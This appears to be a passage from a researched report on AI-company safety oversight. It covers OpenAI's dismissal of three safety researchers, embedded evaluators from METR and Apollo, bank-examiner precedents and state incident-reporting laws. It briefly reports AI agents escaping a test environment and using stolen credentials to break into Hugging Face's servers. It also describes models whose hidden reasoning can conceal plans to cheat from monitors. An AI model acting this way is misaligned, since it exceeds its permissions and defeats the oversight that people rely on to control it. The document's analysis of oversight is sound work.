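Haugen's leak is not the only explanation for Meta's behaviour. In late 2020, Facebook broke up Haugen's civic integrity team and moved its staff elsewhere in the company. Haugen later said this was one reason she lost faith in Facebook. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe another case from before the leak. In 2020, Facebook's researchers found that people who stopped using the site for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The company ended the project without publishing the result. Meta says the method was flawed, because participants who already believed that Facebook was harmful may have expected to feel better. The objection is reasonable,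 but the company could have paid for a better study if it wanted the answer.

Both events came before Haugen's disclosures, so the company had reasons to limit awkward research even when most of it stayed internal. The leak probably made the limits stricter and gave lawyers a larger role in enforcing them.

A duty to publish whatever researchers find would not fully solve this problem, because the company could commission fewer studies. The duty would also need to require the research. The EU's Digital Services Act partly does this. Since 2023, it has required the largest platforms, including Facebook and Instagram, to assess each year the risks they pose to children and report to regulators. The platforms still assess themselves, so their researchers and lawyers could have the same arguments about wording.

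### OpenAI's joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor in the company, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. It had no duty to report to a regulator or the public. Even so, people at the two companies reportedly bypassed it, or came close to doing so, on several occasions:

- In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on some users of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board had not approved the test. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, but later confirmed both the test and the lack of a review.
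- That winter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.
- In 2023, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

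The Indian test is the best-established case because Microsoft admitted it. The other two come from Keach Hagey's 2025 book on Altman, *The Optimist*. Its accounts of them reflect the recollections of people involved in the attempt to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and may leave out an innocent misunderstanding about a new procedure.

OpenAI's board seems to have depended partly on luck to find out what was happening. Kokotajlo says the board learned of the test in India from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. Hagey writes that one director heard about it from an employee after a meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it.

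The board had no duty to report to a regulator, so fear that it would do so cannot explain these cases. Haste is a more likely explanation, because OpenAI and Microsoft were racing to release products and even a friendly reviewer takes time. The cases are fairly strong evidence that managers will bypass an overseer who has no external reporting duty, but they don't show whether such a duty would make this more or less common. A duty might have helped in one respect, because if Microsoft had needed to send a regulator the board's approval before testing a model on the public, somebody would have had to notice that the approval did not exist.

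### Warnings that did not change decisions

Safety staff can also have access to executives and still fail to persuade them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

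Two employees had reportedly warned executives about part of the problem months earlier, saying that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to OpenAI, citing the New York Times, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

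These employees, like Lehman's chief risk officer, were heard but did not win the argument. An external reporting duty might have helped, because an outside body would have heard the warning before the agents reached Hugging Face. Instead, Congress had to rely on what OpenAI chose to mention. The lawmakers complained that the company's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had omitted the warnings.

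OpenAI's economists have had a different dispute with the company, about publishing their research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises a report by WIRED magazine that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about releasing negative findings, such as data on jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over this. One, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI models. Here too the company seems to have worried about what outsiders would read, but the economists already had the data and instead lost control over what happened to their conclusions.

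### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

The first news reports described a leak. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's account that the three had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and described on social media what the company had told them.

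| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | How Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was the job |
| Balesni | Helped investigate the break-in, and worked with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning visible | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Did not share the company's intellectual property, and removed sensitive details from documents |
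| Wang | Helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given Wang access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked |

Wang's case looks different from the others because it did not obviously involve anyone outside OpenAI. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that emails from both inboxes appeared together, which made it hard to tell whom a message was meant for. They say Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. If that is accurate, dismissal seems a harsh response to a failure by the IT department. OpenAI has not published its own version of the incident.

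Korbak's case comes closest to a dispute over external reporting. A technical contact has to answer an investigator's questions, often quickly. If METR asks why a monitor missed one of the agents' messages, the contact might have to explain how the monitor works, which could reveal a detail of the model that OpenAI considers secret. The contact then has to choose between an incomplete answer and a possible breach. Korbak says the company told him its reason verbally, without saying which communications it objected to.

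OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

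The phrase "went beyond" suggests that OpenAI's complaint included some of the work with the evaluator. Yet *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company, in a statement to Fortune, described a pattern of misconduct without linking the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The two statements are compatible if METR was a minor part of the case, but then it is odd that Korbak remembers it as the only reason anyone gave.

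### What OpenAI was investigating

Later reports suggest that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak to the press. On 1 September, the technology publication The Information reported on Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Safety researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. If more of that reasoning is hidden, they may miss a model's plan to cheat or break a rule.

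OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. Constantin reports that OpenAI found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Greenblatt.

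Disappearing messages prove little by themselves, because people use them both to hide leaks and as a routine precaution against a lost phone. But with the messages gone, OpenAI cannot check exactly what the researchers wrote, and the researchers cannot clear themselves by showing it. OpenAI had let Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, see internal records about the Hugging Face incident, so some contact between their staff was clearly acceptable, but that would not have given anyone permission to discuss the design of an unrelated model.

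The researchers deny being the source of the article and say they never shared confidential information outside the company. They also say the leak damaged their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that hide a model's reasoning. This is plausible, because rivals are less likely to negotiate with people they suspect of talking to journalists. But someone could also leak to put public pressure on those companies, so this doesn't rule the researchers out as the source.

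Much of the disagreement is about authority. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during it, and that they followed the norms of the time. They say Balesni discussed the work on visible reasoning with directors and senior executives and kept his managers informed. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher could have permission to talk to an outside group and still disclose too much.

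OpenAI does have secrets worth protecting. A short description of a new design could save a competitor months of work, and a safety organisation has no automatic right to it. OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a harmless set of ideas sent to three outside researchers for comment. He also said the company had earlier reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal.

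If Aschenbrenner's account is right, the memo to the directors caused trouble even though it stayed inside the company, just as reports to the board caused trouble for some internal auditors. An employer that wants to remove a critic may also find it easier to cite a document sent outside than one sent to its own board. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell a genuine breach of information policy from a pretext, because the company would describe both in the same words.

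### Are other researchers now afraid to speak?

In their letter, the three researchers say that the dismissals, and OpenAI's statements about them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They argue that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone at the company has to guess what is allowed. In a post quoted by NPR, Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

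The mechanism is plausible because even a small risk of dismissal can make a researcher more careful. Suppose a researcher would lose $5 million in company shares by leaving, and thinks a frank conversation with METR carries a 1% risk of dismissal. The conversation has an expected cost of $50,000, and the researcher gets nothing for having it. Vague rules make even a permitted conversation feel dangerous, but clear rules could bring the risk close to zero for the conversations they allow.

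There is much less direct evidence that this has happened. The main source is the letter, which the researchers published a week after they had left the building. Forlini describes continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff, and Wang said that people inside were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three. No current employee has publicly described keeping quiet because of the dismissals, but that is poor evidence either way, since a frightened employee is unlikely to tell a reporter about it.

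It would help to know whether safety staff raised fewer concerns after October, or whether METR's questions took longer to answer. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July 2026 calling for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI. A sharp fall in signatures on a similar letter would also be suggestive, though people might decline to sign because they disagreed with its wording.

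OpenAI's response gives some reason for optimism. The letter asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with safety organisations. In a memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. But agreeing takes little effort, and clear written rules would be better evidence of a change.

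By their own account, Korbak and colleagues had excellent access before October, even though they were in regular contact with outside researchers: Korbak had helped to find out why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Balesni was in discussions with executives and directors. Critics of external reporting would expect them to complain that coworkers hid things from them, but they do not. They fear instead that the remaining safety staff will say less, both to outsiders and to their own managers.

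In the short run, this could even improve the remaining researchers' access. An engineer who thinks safety staff are now afraid to talk to METR has less reason to hide a problem from those staff. METR would then learn less, but OpenAI's researchers might know as much as before or more.

None of the three had a legal duty to report to METR. OpenAI had invited METR voluntarily, and Korbak's job was to make the arrangement work. He therefore faced many of the risks of external reporting but had no law to point to when the company objected. A statutory duty could at least have specified which questions he had to answer. It would have helped Balesni less, since the talks he held with other companies went well beyond any single investigation, and it probably would not have helped Wang at all.

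On 29 October, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. That answer would be especially useful, because a company that has dismissed only people who broke a written rule is easier to trust than one whose dismissals all involve people who talked to outsiders. But a letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer.

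## Outside evaluators working inside companies

When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it depended on an OpenAI employee to answer its technical questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let evaluators from METR and other organisations work inside the companies, with some of the access that employees have. Everyone these evaluators meet knows that they are there to publish. If staff hide things from people who report outside the company, they will probably hide things from these evaluators too.

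Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this kind of access in September 2026. He cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, which is useful but not very encouraging. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's promise and attacks it.

### Examiners who worked inside banks

Before the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed teams of examiners inside several of the largest American banks, which it supervises. In 2009, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why these teams had not done more to prevent the crisis. Beim interviewed the New York Fed's staff for the *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009).

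Beim found that examiners deferred too much to the banks. They looked less hard for problems and did not follow them up forcefully, partly because they believed they needed a good relationship with the bank to keep getting information. One employee told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Capture means a regulator starts to side with the firms it regulates.

These examiners had a legal right to the bank's records, but examiners often learn which records to ask for when a banker volunteers information. Some of the softening also came from within the New York Fed, where examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses and managers watered down findings until everyone could agree on them.

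A few years later, Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs, secretly taped meetings that captured the same worry about information. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014. After the examiners had questioned Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, one of Segarra's colleagues worried that Goldman would stop disclosing such deals if the examiners seemed too critical. The New York Fed had dismissed Segarra in 2012. She sued, saying it had punished her for refusing to change a finding about Goldman. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts threw out the case.

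Beim's interviews show that examiners acted on the fear that banks would withhold information from a tougher examiner, but not what the banks would have withheld. They also took place just after a disaster, when deference was easy to blame. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential, so the banks were not worried about publication. An evaluator who publishes might be under more pressure to go easy on the company, because the company has more to lose. But outside readers can notice when a published report is too gentle, whereas nobody outside the New York Fed could read the examiners' work.

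### The dispute over HSBC's monitor

A court case about the British bank HSBC dealt more directly with publication. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle American accusations, including that it had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through its accounts. Prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charges after five years if the bank reformed. Under the deal, HSBC accepted an independent monitor, the former prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, who checked its progress and reported to the Justice Department.

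John Gleeson, the judge in the case, received one of Cherkasky's reports in 2015 and kept it secret at first. Hubert Moore, a customer with a complaint about an HSBC mortgage, asked to see it. In January 2016, Gleeson ordered the court to publish the report with some parts blacked out.

HSBC and the Justice Department appealed. They argued that HSBC's employees would be less willing to talk to the monitor if his reports became public, that criminals could use the report as a guide to the bank's weaknesses, and that foreign regulators might stop cooperating. Gleeson had thought that blacking out the sensitive parts would deal with such concerns.

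In *United States v. HSBC Bank USA* (2017), a federal appeals court in New York kept the report secret, but for a different reason. Judges had no general role in supervising the agreement between HSBC and the prosecutors, so the report was not a court document that the public has a right to see. The appeals court therefore did not need to decide whether publication would have silenced anyone.

The argument about employees is weaker than it first appears. Cherkasky already reported to prosecutors, who could harm a guilty banker far more than a newspaper could. An employee willing to talk to him anyway might not be much more worried about publication, especially if the published version left out names. Prosecutors had also released a summary of Cherkasky's findings in April 2015, which described senior managers in HSBC's American investment bank resisting criticism from internal auditors. So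 the monitor was learning unflattering things about senior managers while reporting to outsiders. But HSBC had promised to cooperate with Cherkasky and could face prosecution if it didn't, whereas AI companies face no such threat if they stop cooperating with an evaluator.

### What the AI companies agreed to

Evaluators used to test an AI model mainly when it was finished and about to go on sale. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Tests of the model also cannot reveal risks that come from the company's procedures, such as monitoring that misses some of the places where the model runs. The problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before the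 final version that outsiders would normally have tested.

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to announce that it had let in embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses. Evaluators can look at this material and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic says they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

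EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provided the six-person METR team with desks and equipment and can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Ten days later, the company published seven principles for outside assessors (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor reveals them. Security researchers often give companies such a delay, because publishing an unrepaired weakness helps attackers. But a company could also use the time to fix only the example in the report and then call the finding out of date.

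OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models. The terms come from the evaluators' own announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and from the long extracts in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

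| Evaluator | Who enters | What they see | What they may publish | What the company may remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Risk assessments, without a company veto | Non-public information, though METR may say so and say whether a finding depended on it |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Selected models, including unfinished versions, with training data, test results, monitoring records and some employees | Two reports, including the questions Apollo could not assess | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
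| METR at OpenAI | METR staff | Models and records from OpenAI's largest training run of one type | Findings about misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings | The insides of models, to help monitor and correct training | Some lessons, though the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |
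| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models, selected safety tests, many transcripts and some safety documents | Findings about released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's, since METR can look around Anthropic's systems. Each evaluator at OpenAI has agreed to study particular questions and gets what it needs for those. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

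Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Hardly any of the studies of auditors, compliance officers or inspectors general had a record like this. The record will omit anything Transluce did not know to request, but publishing refusals gives a company a reason to refuse less often.

Goodfire's role is closer to an adviser's. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. In effect, OpenAI has given some of the advising to one organisation and most of the public checking to three others. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that people are franker with separate advisers than with monitors, so OpenAI's staff may tell Goodfire more than they tell Apollo.

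These terms deal mainly with models, data and documents, and none gives an evaluator much of a role in decisions. An evaluator could see every test result and still be absent when executives decide whether the results are good enough to continue. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the OpenAI agreement, warned that embedding might achieve little if the findings had little influence on such decisions.

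### Talking to employees

Under an unusual rule it has agreed to, Apollo cannot publish information based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions that one of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could then do the following:

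1. It could look for evidence of its own, such as a gap in the monitor's records. If it found one, it could report the gap, although OpenAI could ask it to remove confidential details.
2. If it found nothing, it could ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account.
3. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions. It could not publish the account itself.

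The rule has some advantages. The engineer may have the dates wrong, or may not know that a second monitor was running, and OpenAI can fairly object if a public report presents a remark from the lunch queue as established fact. The rule may also make employees more relaxed, because they know that a careless sentence will not appear in print a month later. And OpenAI cannot secretly block a damaging point, because the public learns of any refusal.

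But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm that the monitor was off, it reveals that someone may have talked about it. If only three engineers knew, their manager will have few people to suspect. An ombudsman can wait to raise a complaint until it could have come from many people, but Apollo has only four months. An engineer who remembers that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October may decide not to mention the monitor.

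The company also has some control over which employees talk to the evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees who may talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could do more harm than the rule on publication, because the employee most likely to approach an evaluator unasked is one who has noticed something the people on the list have not.

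Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx also said that none of them could read OpenAI's internal chat messages on Slack. Those messages would show an evaluator which problems worried staff before anybody wrote a formal document. Frances Haugen found much of the Facebook research on a similar internal network, which may be one reason companies are reluctant to open theirs to outside evaluators.

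OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. That may well be true of the models, since several evaluators can study unreleased ones, but access to people and their conversations is much more restricted.

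The companies' concern about secrets is reasonable too. An evaluator who works at OpenAI this month may work at Anthropic next month, and METR has people dealing with both. Even an honest evaluator could find it hard to forget how one company solved a problem while watching another struggle with it.

### METR and the companies' goodwill

METR has been unusually frank about how its need for access affects what it writes. In February and March 2026, it assessed the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company on what could be made public, and published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

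The companies had no right to approve the final report. METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval. But the companies kept several other kinds of control:

- Until it had approved any of its non-public information for the report, a company could leave the project without METR telling anyone.
- A company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
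- The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. One result was the option to leave silently. METR also objected only to redactions it thought were fairly important, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

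A careful editor might have cut the omitted claims anyway, though they have attracted attention. Keeping equally weak claims that flattered the companies would be more worrying, and outsiders cannot check whether METR did so. METR's decision to accept most redactions may matter more. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note, and readers have only its word that these were unimportant.

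The lack of comparisons is also a loss. For a reader who wants to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least well, a ranking would be more useful than most of the other details. But a company that expected to come last would probably have withdrawn silently. Because companies could leave, METR got four participants and a gentler report. A harsher report on two companies might have been more informative, or it might have covered only the two with the least to hide.

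Much of this resembles what Beim found at the New York Fed, where examiners also went easy on banks to keep information coming. METR is in a weaker position than those examiners because it has no legal right to any records. Unlike them, however, it has told its readers about the compromise.

METR's other work suggests that companies tolerate a fair amount of criticism. In the same month, METR (2026) used non-public material supplied by Anthropic to review part of the company's report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but said Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR later reviewed Anthropic's planned revisions to the report, but recommended that readers use its review of the original version.

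Anthropic kept working with METR after this. In August, METR began a much larger assessment there, and in October Anthropic announced the employee-like access. OpenAI also signed an agreement with METR, less than three months after METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in. Neither company excluded METR after its public criticism. They may have had little choice, since both had publicly promised to admit evaluators, and dropping the best-known one right after a critical report would have looked very bad. A company under less scrutiny might behave differently.

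### Conclusions without most of the evidence

In the August assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had broad access, and Anthropic could redact the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff between 12 August and 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

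METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and that METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

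METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compared Anthropic's public claims with a private version of the company's report and other internal data. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic there too, about whether some models might already have crossed a warning threshold.

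Heavy redaction is a sign of good access, because Anthropic would have had little to remove if it had shown METR only harmless material. The right to redact may even be why METR saw so much. Suppose a company gains 10 from showing an evaluator a new training method, because a credible outside report reassures customers and governments. It would lose 100 if everything were published, 95 from competitors copying the method and 5 from an embarrassing finding. Without a right to redact, the company hides the method. If it can redact the method but not the finding, it gains 10 and loses 5, so it shows the evaluator the method.

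These numbers are invented, and they depend on everyone being able to separate commercial secrets from embarrassing facts, which often overlap. Disclosing that a company skipped a safety test to save three weeks would be embarrassing, but it could also reveal the timing of its training runs, which is commercially sensitive. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This is a sensible rule, but OpenAI will seldom give that as its reason. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive Transluce's complete findings in any case, so the directors can see what the company removed.

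The public has to take more on trust because other experts now cannot examine the hidden evidence. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

Cotra (2026), a researcher on AI risk, had objected to this kind of arrangement some weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors can publish a short opinion on secret accounts because accountants largely agree on how to measure profits and debts. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and AI companies do not make standard claims about it that an auditor could check. Cotra argues that people need to see the evidence to develop such standards, and cannot do so if they must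 rely on an evaluator's private judgement.

Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is still serious, for safety as well as commercial reasons. If METR had published a method that speeds up AI research, other companies might have used it, and an assessment meant to reduce a risk would have increased it. But outsiders cannot judge how much of the removed evidence was that dangerous. One partial remedy would be to let a second organisation, such as a government institute, read the complete version and say whether it agrees with METR. Delaying publication would also help with secrets that lose their value in a year or two.

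### Who can end the arrangement?

Gyges's main complaint is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison work for the government, and a bank cannot remove them. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Professional rules would often bar a financial auditor with such ties from doing the audit.

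The criticism about authority is hard to answer. An evaluator can do little more than resign in protest and say why, which would embarrass the company somewhat. Several proposals would legally require AI companies to admit evaluators. Even then, evaluators could become too deferential, as Beim's examiners did although they had legal authority.

Social ties can help evaluators learn about problems but make them less willing to criticise. An engineer may tell a friend at METR about a problem that they wouldn't mention to a stranger, and METR says that an Anthropic employee started one of its earlier projects at the company, which tested Anthropic's defences from the inside. The same friendship could make METR reluctant to write that the engineer's team had been careless. The auditors in Quebec made the same bargain with their top managers, but METR publishes much of what it learns.

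Critics of OpenAI are more concerned about how little access the company has given. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that evaluators would achieve their purpose only with real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and that OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak is not a neutral source, but Mowshowitz, who praises the choice of evaluators and is glad the programme exists, agrees that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under an accord that AI companies signed at the White House. That accord asks only that companies work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

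A narrow first agreement might be sensible if later ones are broader. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. By then, Transluce should have published its list of what OpenAI declined to show it.

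## Ways to structure a safety team at a frontier AI developer

Embedded evaluators leave when their agreement ends, and much of what they learn comes from the company's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers founded, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. So a developer still has to decide whom its safety team advises, whom the team answers to, and who tells the government when something goes wrong. New laws have partly settled the last question.

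### What companies must report

The first of these laws, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. A company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

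The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a death after a company loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents apparently hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a similar break-in might count only as the fourth kind, if at all.

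Regular reports fill some of the gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), copies much of this but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start when the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it cannot wait for a complete investigation. The governor signed the amendments in March, and they take effect in January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and is the only one of the three states to require a yearly audit by an independent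 third party.

In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the code's signatories. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office gained power to enforce the Act against these companies in August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

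| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for staff protection, 2028 for audits | AI Office can enforce the underlying law since August 2026 |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
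| Other risk information for the authorities | Summary of internal risks, usually every three months | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Published reports before release, and an annual audit | Full report on each model by its release |
| Protection for safety staff | Yes | None in this law | Yes | A promise not to retaliate |

In all four cases, the duty to report falls on the company. New York requires large developers to name three contacts, but only to receive the government's inquiries. An earlier New York State Senate bill would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for companies to put particular executives in charge of risk, but it still places the reporting duty on the company.

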